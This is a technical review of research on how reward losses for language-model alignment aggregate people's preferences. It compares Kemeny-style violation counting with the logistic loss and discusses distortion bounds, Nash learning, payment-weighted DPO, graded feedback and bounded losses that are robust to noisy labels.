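In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) investigate whether a better reward model or better data could make up for the failures under linear rewards. They treat written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters. A reward model that violates Pareto optimality can then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more harmful than another. The axiom also applies more often in this setting, because a few principles will often agree, while a large crowd of annotators rarely does.

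They first replace the weighted sum with a polynomial, which can fit more complicated patterns. For any fixed degree d, they construct d(d + 1) + 2 responses (four for a linear reward, 112 for a polynomial of degree 10) on which a wide class of losses, including the logistic loss, still fails both axioms. Two thirds of the voters disagree with the remaining third about every pair except a pair of near-copies, which all voters rank the same way. Fitting the disputed pairs determines the whole polynomial, which then ranks the near-copies in the wrong order.

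They prove a similar result for Pareto optimality with small neural networks that have one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks on fixed embeddings and to transformers of a fixed size.

In these proofs, the model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen so that it violates Pareto optimality. If the responses were fixed first, a flexible enough model could give each one any reward, and the logistic loss would again respect unanimous preferences. The theorems therefore show that no fixed amount of flexibility guarantees Pareto optimality, but they don't show how often large reward models violate it.

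Hollender and Kraiczy also explain the failure with a one-person example. Suppose the learned weights must form a vector of length 1, and the person weights two features 0.5 and 1. Response A has features 1 and 0, B has 0 and 0, and C has -0.1 and 0.1, so the person prefers A to C and C to B. Widening the gaps between A and the other two responses reduces the logistic loss most, because A is far from both. Minimizing the loss therefore puts almost all the weight on the first feature, with weights of about 1.00 and 0.06, which ranks B above C even though the person prefers C.

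When the length of the weights is limited, minimising the loss favours the longest and most common comparisons. With several voters, no explicit limit is necessary, because their disagreements already penalise large gaps. With a single voter, arc counting would return that voter's own ranking, which has no violations. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change the number of violations, so raising the limit wouldn't affect arc counting.

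### What more even data can fix

If the logistic loss neglects short and rare comparisons, a developer could rescale all comparisons to the same length. Each comparison is the difference between two lists of features, which has a direction and a length. With linear rewards, a person's preference depends only on the direction, so dividing every difference by its length leaves all the preferences unchanged but gives short comparisons more influence on the loss. In the example with near-copies, this change alone puts C2 above C.

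Giving all comparisons the same length isn't enough in general, because some directions may still be more common than others. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a broad class of convex losses respects every unanimous preference, even on comparisons that nobody has made, if all comparisons have the same length, every direction is equally common, and at least two voters' preferences point in different directions. If every direction is equally common but length varies with direction, the logistic loss can still violate a unanimous preference.

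In this idealised setting, we can work out what the logistic loss returns. A violation costs exactly the score gap more than a satisfied comparison at the same distance, so we can write

log(1 + e^(-g)) = (log(1 + e^g) + log(1 + e^(-g))) / 2 - g/2.

The first part depends only on the size of the gap, and its sum over all directions depends only on the length of the weight vector. The second part is lowest when the weight vector points along the average of the voters' directions, each scaled to length 1. If every voter prefers one response to another, the average direction also ranks it higher, so the unanimous preference survives.

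Arc counting also respects unanimous preferences on such data. The share of a voter's comparisons that the chosen direction violates is the angle between that direction and the voter's, divided by 180 degrees. If the chosen direction goes against a unanimous preference, rotating it can bring it closer to every voter's direction, which lowers everyone's violations. The choice of penalty therefore does not affect Pareto optimality under these conditions.

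The choice of penalty affects majority consistency, which strictly convex losses fail. Suppose 51% of voters have one direction and 49% have another at a right angle to it. Arc counting returns the majority's direction, while the logistic loss returns a compromise 44 degrees away from the majority's. If two voters in every hundred switch sides, the arc-counting result turns by 90 degrees and the logistic result by about 2.

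Hollender and Kraiczy use this jump to question whether majority consistency is desirable, since people may prefer a gradual compromise in many applications. A compromise seems reasonable to me when the two directions represent principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, because a developer normally wants some of each. It is harder to defend when only one response can win and most people prefer the one that loses.

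Xiao and colleagues raise the related objection that if three of five people prefer one response, a language model that always gives that response doesn't reflect the preferences of the other two. They propose an axiom called preference matching, which requires a method to return probabilities that reproduce the split on every pair, if any exist. In this example, the model would give the two responses 60% and 40% of the time. Such probabilities exist exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds, and converting the fitted rewards into probabilities then recovers them. A Kemeny ranking can't meet this axiom on its own, because a 51 to 49 split and a 99 to 1 split give the same order.

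## Does either penalty serve what people want most?

When people disagree, a developer might aim for the highest average utility, where utility is a number for how much a response is worth to a particular person. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies this kind of aim with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. If a society's preferences between gambles obey the usual axioms of rational choice, and the society is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities.

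Arc counting and the logistic loss both use only people's choices, not their utilities. A mild preference can produce the same label as a strong one.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 60 people get a utility of 0.1 from response X and 0 from Y, while another 40 get 1 from Y and 0 from X. The average utility is 0.06 for X and 0.40 for Y. If everyone chooses the response they like better, X wins by 60 to 40. Arc counting and the logistic loss both rank X first. Reducing the 60 people's utility for X from 0.1 to 0.001 would not change any votes.

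The votes carry more information if people sometimes choose the response they like less, and do so more often when the difference is small. Suppose each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, choosing X over Y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(-s × d)), where d is X's utility minus Y's for that person and s measures how reliably people choose. With s = 4.6, someone picks a response worth 0 over one worth 1 only 1% of the time, but the 60 people who mildly prefer X pick Y 39% of the time. X gets only 37% of the judgements, so both penalties rank Y first.

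This correction has a limit, because nobody can choose a response more than 100% of the time. If 85 people have the mild preference and 15 the strong one, X gets 52% of the judgements, even though Y has the higher average utility (0.15 against 0.085). The correction also disappears if people choose reliably between responses that hardly differ. With s = 50, the original group of 100 again splits 60 to 40 in favour of X.

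### How much utility can a method lose?

A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility of the policy the method returns. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility. Gölz and colleagues calculate distortion for RLHF, DPO and Nash learning, assuming unlimited data, utilities between 0 and 1, and people who choose as in the formula above with the same s.

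No method can avoid distortion if each person supplies only one anonymous judgement. Suppose there are many responses, and 18.7% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the rest. The other 81.3% get 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the rest. With s = 4.6, every pair then splits 50 to 50, so the data do not show which response is special. Its average utility is 0.187, against 0.081 for the others. Shrinking the 0.1 towards zero and adjusting the group sizes brings the ratio up to 2.34. The general formula for this limit is

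F = (s/2) × (1 + e^(-s)) / (1 - e^(-s)).

F is close to 1 when s is small and close to s/2 when s is large. Unlimited data from less reliable people therefore reveal more about average utility, because the logistic curve is almost straight when s × d is small.

If each person gives several judgements, a method could in principle use the connections between them to find the special response. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still holds for methods, including RLHF and Nash learning, that rarely return a response that loses a majority vote against every other response.

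A simple inequality links majorities to average utility. For s = 4.6, a person's chance of choosing x over y, minus 1/2, is at most

1.15 × (utility of x) - 0.49 × (utility of y).

The 1.15 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest. The 0.49 is the slope of the straight line from the curve's midpoint to its value at a difference of 1. Because the expression is linear, it also holds for averages over the population. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the expression can't be negative, so y's average utility is at most 1.15 / 0.49 = 2.34 times x's.

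Gölz and colleagues do not analyse arc counting, but their inequality limits its distortion when a Condorcet winner exists. A Kemeny ranking puts that winner first, and the winner beats the response with the highest average utility. Always choosing the winner therefore gives a distortion of at most F, the best that any method can guarantee.

When the majorities form a cycle, a limit of F^2 still holds if every pair has the same number of judgements. Let W be the response at the top of the Kemeny ranking and M the one with the highest average utility. Moving M to the top cannot reduce the violations, so the responses above M together win at least half of their comparisons with it. Their mean utility is therefore at least M's divided by F. Moving W to just below M cannot reduce the violations either, so W wins at least half of its comparisons with the responses it would pass. These are the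 responses above M, with W replaced by M, so their mean utility is at least as high. W's utility is at least this mean divided by F, and therefore at least M's divided by F^2, which is 5.5 for s = 4.6.

For the logistic loss, Gölz and colleagues also proved an upper bound of F^2 on the distortion when nothing ties the policy to a reference model. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowers the bound to 2F, or 4.7. The new bound is close to the best possible, since the distortion is at least about s when s is large.

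These guarantees depend on people sometimes choosing the option they like less. Gölz and colleagues note that if everyone always chooses what they like better, the Borda rule and every rule that always selects a Condorcet winner, including Kemeny's rule, have infinite distortion.

### Nash learning

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes Nash learning from human feedback, which has no scalar reward and produces no ranking. Developers first train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer. They then look for a policy that is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which the policy whose response people prefer wins. Without a constraint to stay near the reference model, the resulting policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

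Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this reproduces a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which chooses a response at random. The probabilities are the equilibrium strategy of a game in which two players each pick a response and the payoff is the majority margin of one response over the other. Linear programming can compute a maximal lottery quickly, whereas finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard.

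In the running example, the majority margins are 8 for A over B, 4 for B over C and 2 for C over A. A rival who always plays A gains 8 whenever the lottery returns B and loses 2 whenever it returns C. To stop the rival from gaining anything overall, the lottery must return C four times as often as B. The same reasoning for the other pairs gives these probabilities:

| Response | Probability | Place, arc counting | Place, logistic loss |
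|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/14 = 29% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2/14 = 14% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 8/14 = 57% | 3 | 2 |

The lottery returns C most often, although neither penalty ranks C first. Always writing A would win 65% of comparisons against a random choice of B or C, but would lose 60% of comparisons against always writing C. The lottery has a lower average win rate than always writing A, but does better against its strongest rival.

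Oddly, this protection can lower an option's probability when more annotators prefer it. If all ten annotators preferred A to B, instead of nine, A's probability would fall from 29% to 25% and C's would rise to 62.5%. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always returns it, so the result matches the top of the Kemeny ranking. In the opening example, where 60 people mildly prefer X and always choose it, Nash learning also returns X every time.

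### What the reference model changes

The proof for Nash learning uses the inequality only once. The Nash learning policy wins at least half of its comparisons with every policy under the same constraint on how far it can move from the reference model. One of those policies has the highest average utility the constraint allows, so by the inequality the distortion is at most F. Gölz and colleagues prove that this bound holds for any reference model, any strength of constraint and any way of sampling pairs that covers every pair.

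RLHF can do much worse under the same constraint. In the earlier example with responses a, b and c, a tiny minority makes the logistic loss rank b above a. Suppose the minority gets a utility of 1 from b and 0 from the others, while everyone else gets 1 from c, 1/s from a and 0 from b. If the reference model almost never writes c, RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b. The table shows how much this can lower average utility.

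| | s = 4.6 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, upper limit with or without the constraint | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| RLHF and DPO, upper limit without the constraint | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| RLHF and DPO, loss in this example with the constraint | 6.4 | about 640 |

Arc counting would put a above b, because most people prefer a, but its order alone would not determine a policy.

The loss in RLHF has no upper limit, for any s, if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the compared responses come from the reference model, which would rule out the mismatch in this example. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao with the subtitle "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner", so the 2025 bounds may not settle how well RLHF performs.

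These results favour Nash learning in the worst case because it compares policies head to head. Arc counting shares this advantage when a Condorcet winner exists. The advantage doesn't come from randomising, which Nash learning does without the constraint only when no response beats all the others.

The sizes of the majorities also matter. *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) reports results for a related setting, where people prefer options closer to them in some space. The best randomised rule has a distortion of 3 if it can use the size of each majority, and 4 if it can use only which side won.

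Worst cases may be rare, and the Borda rule looks better on average. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites a proof that Borda maximises total utility in the limit when utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. It also cites experiments in which Borda usually produced much higher total utility than other rules when people preferred nearby options. These results support the logistic loss when annotators compare every pair equally often.

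### What a direct loss cannot learn

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which both penalties favour a response that nobody strongly wants. Three equally large groups judge short, medium and long summaries:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

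Short and long summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, and medium ones have 1. But if each group's choices follow Bradley-Terry with that group's rewards, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against each of the other two lengths. Medium is therefore the Condorcet winner and has the highest average win rate, so it is the top choice under arc counting, the logistic loss and unconstrained Nash learning.

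The paper also tests how much the Borda order depends on how often each answer appears in comparisons, using 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and rewards estimated from the answers of different political groups. Changing these frequencies could change the order for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. The comparisons are simulated and use survey answers rather than chatbot responses, but the disagreements between groups come from real data.

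Changing the penalty cannot solve the problem with anonymous labels. The paper proves that, with two or more groups, these labels do not determine which response has the highest average reward. If each label comes with another from the same person, developers can estimate how much people differ on a pair of responses and partly correct DPO. In a simulation with three groups, this correction moved the policy from the compromise DPO favoured towards the responses with the highest average reward.

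If every group labels every pair, a direct loss can learn the right policy from only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose one group prefers X to Y by 1 and another prefers Y to X by 3. The chance that both choose Y is 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.26, and the chance that both choose X is 0.73 × 0.05 = 0.035. The first is e^2 times the second, and the exponent, 2, is the sum of the two groups' differences in Y's favour. Halving it gives the average difference, 1. Pooling all the labels instead gives Y a 61% share and a fitted gap of only 0.45.

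The groups in this example disagree 71% of the time, so the method discards most of the data. The paper proves that this waste is unavoidable when there are more than three groups. Any loss that depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference model can find the right policy only if it ignores every disagreement. Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each group, averaging the rewards and using the averages to relabel the data for DPO.

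An experiment with Llama-3-8B used three artificial groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Training on labels that all three groups agreed on raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO, and from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model. However, the researchers redrew each pair's labels until the groups agreed, so the experiment did not account for the harm from discarding data.

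### Asking how much a response is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting the missing information directly. They consider a single developer choosing between models that do well on different prompts. Suppose one model corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and another improves the style of harmless answers on two others. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the developer may still prefer the first. Labels that record only which response is better would be the same whether the medical error mattered a lot or hardly at all. So no algorithm that uses only these labels can always select the preferred model, whatever its penalty.

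Whitfill and Slocum argue that people would correct a spelling mistake almost as reliably as a dangerous medical claim, so both would appear equally important if importance were inferred from choice frequencies. This seems to me a strong objection to defending Bradley-Terry on the grounds that repeated noisy choices reveal how much each improvement matters. It also applies to the distortion bounds, which assume that people choose less reliably when less is at stake.

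Their alternative to DPO, called CDPO, trains the gap in implicit reward to match the amount that a labeller would pay to replace one response with the other. It uses the squared difference between the two as its loss. The labellers reported that naming an amount took about 6% to 10% longer per comparison. Whitfill and Slocum tested the method in three ways:

- Labellers chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. In 401 trials, CDPO favoured the model they preferred 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, of which CDPO got 91.7% right and DPO 33.3%.
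- An existing reward model supplied artificial preferences for training a 7-billion-parameter model. CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO.
- On the real payment data, both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6% for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO). When each comparison counted in proportion to the stated payment, CDPO led by 56.7% to 52.8%.

The artificial test was unusually favourable to CDPO, which received exact reward differences, while DPO received only their signs. Without random mistakes in the labels, DPO could not infer the intensity of preferences. In the real-data test, DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%, which fits the claim that CDPO gives priority to more important differences. Both models were weak on Arena-Hard, where CDPO's win rate against GPT-4 was 5.9% and DPO's was 3.8%.

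All three tests changed both the data and the shape of the loss. A comparison with IPO, which applies a squared loss to ordinary labels, would help separate the two effects.

### Can we compare one person's intensity with another's?

Payments could also help weigh one person's preferences against another's, but a rich person may offer more than a poor one for the same benefit. The labellers also did not have to pay the amounts they stated.

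Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a similar scale. Suppose one labeller offers 10, 20 and 30 for three improvements, and another offers 1, 2 and 3. After the division, their answers are identical. This is fair if the second labeller offers less because they have less money, but it exaggerates their preferences if they care less about the improvements, and we can't determine which is true from the amounts alone.

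Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should get, so it does not settle whether either penalty serves what people want most. The Bradley-Terry approach does not determine these weights either, because someone who chooses twice as carefully looks the same as someone who cares twice as much.

### Graded judgements

A less demanding option is to ask whether one response is slightly better, better or significantly better than another. Researchers often call such labels "ordinal feedback", a term that describes the data and is unrelated to arc counting.

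In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on these grades by dividing score gaps into ranges, one for each grade. For example, "better" might correspond to gaps between 1.5 and 3. With logistic noise, a pair with a true gap of 2 would then receive this grade 35% of the time. The model learns the boundaries together with the rewards, so developers do not have to choose the required gaps by hand, as Llama 2's developers did.

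The researchers compared three versions of their method with three existing ways of using grades, on two datasets, three language models and two benchmarks. The version with the same boundaries in both directions had the best average score in seven of the twelve combinations. In one setting, it made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. Its average wrong-way score gap was also smaller, at 0.5 compared with 3.8, but this difference is harder to interpret because the two models may use different reward scales.

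The method seems fairly robust to noisy grades. Moving every training label by one grade left the RewardBench average between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. Replacing a quarter of the labels at random also did little harm. Predicting the exact grade was much harder. On 448 test examples, the model predicted it correctly 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time.

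A grade can measure how many people prefer a response. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. Such grades can make estimates of the majority more precise, but they don't measure how much each person cares. In the opening example, an annotator who knew everyone's preferences would report 60% for X, and a model trained on that answer would still rank X above Y.

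## Can a language model be trained with an ordinal penalty, and does it help?

Developers can train a language model with a smooth approximation of arc counting. In the most direct tests so far, such a loss did better than the logistic loss, and its advantage was larger when some labels were wrong. Most other proposed replacements for the logistic loss do not penalize every violation equally.

### Turning the step into a slope

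Arc counting cannot guide gradient descent directly, because the count is flat on both sides of its jump.

Lanctot and colleagues get around this with Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO), which replaces the step with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls smoothly from 1 to 0. If g is the score gap in favour of the preferred option, a comparison costs

1 / (1 + e^(g/T)).

T is called the temperature, and a lower temperature makes the curve steeper. The table also gives each comparison's pull on its own gap.

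| Score gap for the preferred option | -4 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, T = 1 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Loss, T = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Pull, T = 1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Pull, T = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

When two scores differ by d, the penalty for a violated comparison exceeds the penalty for a satisfied one by (e^(d/T) - 1) / (e^(d/T) + 1). With T = 1, this difference is 0.46 at d = 1 and 0.96 at d = 4, whereas under the logistic loss it is 1 and 4. The penalty still depends on the gap when the two scores are close, but it never exceeds 1.

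The gradient is largest for pairs with nearly equal scores and shrinks as the score gap grows in either direction. A comparison that the scores strongly contradict therefore has almost no influence on training, whereas under the logistic loss such comparisons have the most.

### What the temperature does

Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model follows if each response's score receives its own random error from a Gumbel distribution. Suppose we multiply such errors by T, add them to all the scores and sort the results. If the preferred response of a pair originally scored g higher than the other, the chance that it ends up below is exactly 1 / (1 + e^(g/T)). The total sigmoid loss is therefore the average number of violations in the random ranking.

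The sigmoid loss is an average of disagreement counts over rankings, and the Kemeny ranking has the lowest count, so no set of scores can bring the loss below that count. When T is small compared with the gaps between scores, the errors rarely change the order, and the loss is close to the count for the scores' own ranking.

When T is large, the sigmoid is almost a straight line, 1/2 - g/(4T). Adding up this line over N comparisons gives

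N/2 - (1/(4T)) × sum of r(i) × (wins of i - losses of i).

This total has no minimum unless something limits the scores. If we add a penalty of c × r(i)^2 for each response, the score that minimizes the total is r(i) = (wins of i - losses of i) / (8cT). When annotators compare every pair equally often, these scores rank the responses in Borda order.

Lanctot and colleagues instead keep all scores between a lower and an upper limit. With a very flat sigmoid, every response with more wins than losses then scores at the upper limit, and every response with more losses than wins scores at the lower limit. The resulting order is only a coarse version of the Borda order. The next table shows the best scores for the running example with T = 1 and a lower limit of 0.

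| Upper limit | Scores for A, B, C | Order | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | A, then B and C tie | 13.6 |
| 3 | 3, 0.9, 0 | A, B, C | 11.9 |
| 10 | 10, 4.7, 0 | A, B, C | 10.1 |

B rises above C once the upper limit exceeds about 1.8, because A is then so far above B that B's comparisons with A pull it down less than its comparisons with C pull it up. The loss then approaches 10, the Kemeny ranking's count. Lanctot and colleagues used limits of 0 and 100 in most of their experiments, and temperatures of 1 and 0.5 for the comparison with Kemeny rankings, so their loss was close to arc counting.

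When all scores start equal, the first full step of gradient descent moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses, whatever the temperature. Every gap is zero, so every comparison contributes equally to the gradient. The same is true of the logistic loss, and the two losses differ only once some gaps have grown.

### Condorcet winners, limits and local minima

The sigmoid losses of two opposite judgements add up to 1 whatever the scores, so the judgements cancel. Nine judgements for A over B and one against have a total loss of 1 + 8 / (1 + e^(g/T)), which is a constant plus the loss for the majority margin of 8 judgements. This cancellation happens in the ordinary sum, whereas Duchi and colleagues had to group judgements on the same query first.

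Lanctot and colleagues use this to prove that, at the global minimum of the loss, a Condorcet winner always has the highest score allowed. The winner has a positive majority margin over each rival, so raising its score lowers the loss on every pair that includes it and doesn't change the loss on the other pairs.

The theorem does not rule out a tie. In the earlier five-voter example, A ties with C, the Condorcet winner, at the upper limit if the limits differ by less than about 2.9 times the temperature.

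Without limits on the scores, the sigmoid loss has no minimum, because widening the gaps between scores in a Kemeny ranking can always bring the loss closer to the count of disagreements. We can therefore learn little about preferences from the spacing of the scores. In the running example, with limits of 0 and 100 and T = 1, B scores about 50, roughly halfway between A and C, even though the majority for A over B is twice as large as the one for B over C.

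The sigmoid loss is also not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck. With T = 1, a comparison with a gap of -20 has a gradient of about two billionths, so training would take an extremely long time to reverse the order. Lanctot and colleagues start with equal scores, where the gradient is largest, but this doesn't guarantee reaching the global minimum.

Two other methods were also tried. The first, sigmoidal programming, divides the possible scores into regions and discards those that cannot contain the minimum. It can get as close to the minimum as desired, but its running time may grow exponentially, and numerical problems made it unreliable with five or more options. The second uses a Fenchel-Young loss, which is convex and depends on how many places each option is from its position in a vote. This loss is easier to minimise, but it no longer counts violations, and in the five-voter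 example it puts A first, as Elo does.

### Elections, simulated contests and Diplomacy

Lanctot and colleagues compared SCO rankings with Kemeny rankings using 12,680 sets of rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of data from elections, sports and other sources. They computed exact Kemeny rankings for the 865 sets with at most ten options. On average, the two methods disagreed on 0% to 4.3% of pairs, depending on the number of options. Disagreement was highest for sets with six options, where 4.3% is about two thirds of one pair out of 15.

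In every group with up to 500 options, SCO also ranked the Condorcet winner first in 92% to 100% of cases where one existed. With more than 500 options, the figure fell to 56%. The theorem applies only to the global minimum, so these failures suggest that gradient descent did not reach it.

The simulated contests described earlier had four players each. SCO recovered the true order most accurately when at least 59% of all possible pairs had never met. If the organisers matched players at random, this threshold fell to 38%. The simulations had little noise, since the standard deviation was 30 for players' skill but only 5 for their performance in a contest. The results are therefore better evidence about missing comparisons than about contradictory ones.

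The largest test used 31,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, from a website with 52,958 players. Lanctot and colleagues fitted rankings to about 28,000 games and tested them on the other 3,000, repeating this with 50 random splits. A game's final order contains 21 pairs of players, so random guessing would get 10.5 pairs wrong on average.

| Method | Average number of pairs wrong, out of 21 |
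|---|---|
| SCO, Fenchel-Young loss | 8.05 |
| SCO, sigmoid loss | 8.10 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Plurality | 8.57 |

The error rate on pairs was 38.6% for the sigmoid loss and 39.7% for Elo, a small difference. The SCO figures are also the lowest points on curves that later rose, probably because of overfitting, so choosing the stopping point from the test results makes SCO look better than it should. The Fenchel-Young loss doesn't count violations but did slightly better than the sigmoid, so the lead over Elo may have little to do with counting them.

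SCO gives each player a separate score. It does not score text, and Lanctot and colleagues leave its use in training language models to future work.

### A bounded loss inside DPO

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with the same sigmoid in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. Their method, SymPO, replaces DPO's logistic loss with this sigmoid at T = 1, so g is the gap in implicit reward. They also tested a ramp loss, which falls linearly from 1 at g = -1 to 0 at g = 1 and is flat elsewhere.

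Both losses are symmetric, which means that the loss at g and the loss at -g add up to a constant K. Suppose a share e of the labels is flipped at random. The expected loss on a comparison is then

(1 - e) × loss(g) + e × loss(-g) = (1 - 2e) × loss(g) + e × K.

If fewer than half of the labels are flipped, this has the same minimum as the loss on the correct labels. Arc counting has the same property if a tie counts as half a violation.

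With the logistic loss, randomly flipped labels shrink the gaps between scores. If g is the gap in the right direction, the expected loss is log(1 + e^(-g)) plus g times the share of flipped labels, and the second term penalises a large g. This does not change the order of a single pair, but it can change the order when the model scores many responses with the same parameters.

A loss can be symmetric without being ordinal. Nishimori and colleagues also test the "unhinged" loss, 1 - g, which is 2g higher for a violated comparison than for a satisfied one at the same distance. A very flat sigmoid approaches this straight line. Robustness to random flips is therefore not unique to losses that count violations.

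They argue that the result also covers systematic errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's responses over GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. The argument holds for a bias towards whichever response appears first, if the order of presentation is random. But if GPT-4's response deserves to win 40% of comparisons and annotators wrongly give it 40% of the rest, it receives 64% of the labels. Both a symmetric loss and arc counting would then rank it first, although it should come second.

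Nishimori and colleagues also claim that minimising any of a broad class of losses, including the logistic loss, recovers the true order whenever majorities agree with that order. Their proof assumes that the model can choose the gap on each pair separately. This assumption fails with three responses, as in the earlier example with majorities of 60%, 60% and 90%, where the logistic loss ranks B above A. For the sigmoid loss, the conclusion holds if scores are unbounded, because the loss can approach the lowest violation count only when the scores follow a Kemeny ranking.

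They prove that a reward with the correct order leads to a better policy than the reference model, though the improvement may be small. In the earlier example with true rewards of 3, 2.9 and 0, the reference model's average reward is 1.45. Training on rewards of 3, 0.1 and 0, which have the correct order, raises the average to 1.75, but training on the true rewards raises it to 2.75.

SymPO also makes DPO's problem with infinite gaps worse. When people disagree about a pair, DPO's logistic loss has a finite best gap, but SymPO's sigmoid loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even if the majority is only 51 to 49. At the optimum, the rejected response would have zero probability, so in practice SymPO depends on training ending long before that point.

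### Tests with flipped labels

Nishimori and colleagues first trained small networks to identify which of two handwritten digits was larger. They generated 10,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, using each digit's value as its reward, then flipped some at random. The table shows the networks' accuracy on new pairs.

| Share of labels flipped | Logistic | Sigmoid | Ramp | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
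| 0% | 89.8% | 91.2% | 92.2% | 77.7% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 88.9% | 89.9% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 86.8% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 80.9% | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 61.6% |

This experiment changed only the loss and used data in which a known number of labels had been flipped. Models trained with the sigmoid and ramp losses were much more accurate than those trained with the logistic loss when many labels were flipped. They were slightly more accurate even when no labels were flipped, although the labels then followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

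One likely reason is that the networks went through the data a hundred times, which is enough to memorise many wrong labels. When a network's prediction contradicts a label, the logistic loss still has a large gradient, while the bounded losses have almost none. Developers usually train reward models for a single pass, so they might see a smaller benefit.

The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 20,000 comparisons from each of two datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses and then trained it on the comparisons for one pass, with beta at 0.1 for every loss. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses. The table gives the share of the model's responses that GPT-4o-mini preferred, averaged over ten random seeds for generating them.

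| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic, sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback, sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid's lead grows from 1.3 and 3.0 points without flips to 2.5 and 5.2 points when 40% of labels are wrong. cDPO and rDPO, two other versions of DPO designed for noisy labels, did no better than ordinary DPO overall, even though rDPO was given the true error rate. A mixture of the logistic and sigmoid losses from ROPO, another method, did about as well as the pure sigmoid on the Anthropic data but worse on UltraFeedback at high error rates.

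The sigmoid already had part of its lead before any labels were flipped. This may be because the original labels contain errors, or because a beta of 0.1 suits the sigmoid better. Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the choice of beta mattered more than the choice among convex losses, so a fairer test would tune beta for each loss.

The flips were also equally likely on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real annotators make more mistakes when two responses are similar.

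### How many comparisons do trained models violate?

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that the usual training leaves many violations, which strengthens the case for counting them directly. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a policy gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Well-known models trained with RLHF or DPO scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

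On the AlpacaFarm dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO had a ranking accuracy of 42%, which is worse than guessing. Length explains some of this, because preferred responses tend to be longer and a longer response usually has a lower probability. Adjusting for length raised the accuracy to 54%. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training on accurate preference shares would give an accuracy between 90% and 100% without this adjustment, depending on beta.

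They also tracked DPO training on Anthropic's dialogues in three models with up to seven billion parameters, dividing the training pairs by whether the starting model ranked them correctly. In the run they describe in most detail, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the misranked pairs by the time the loss on new data was lowest. The loss fell mainly because DPO widened the gaps on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

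These figures measure the order of the policy's own probabilities, not of the implicit rewards. Replacing the logistic loss with a sigmoid would not remove this mismatch, because SymPO also counts violations by implicit reward.

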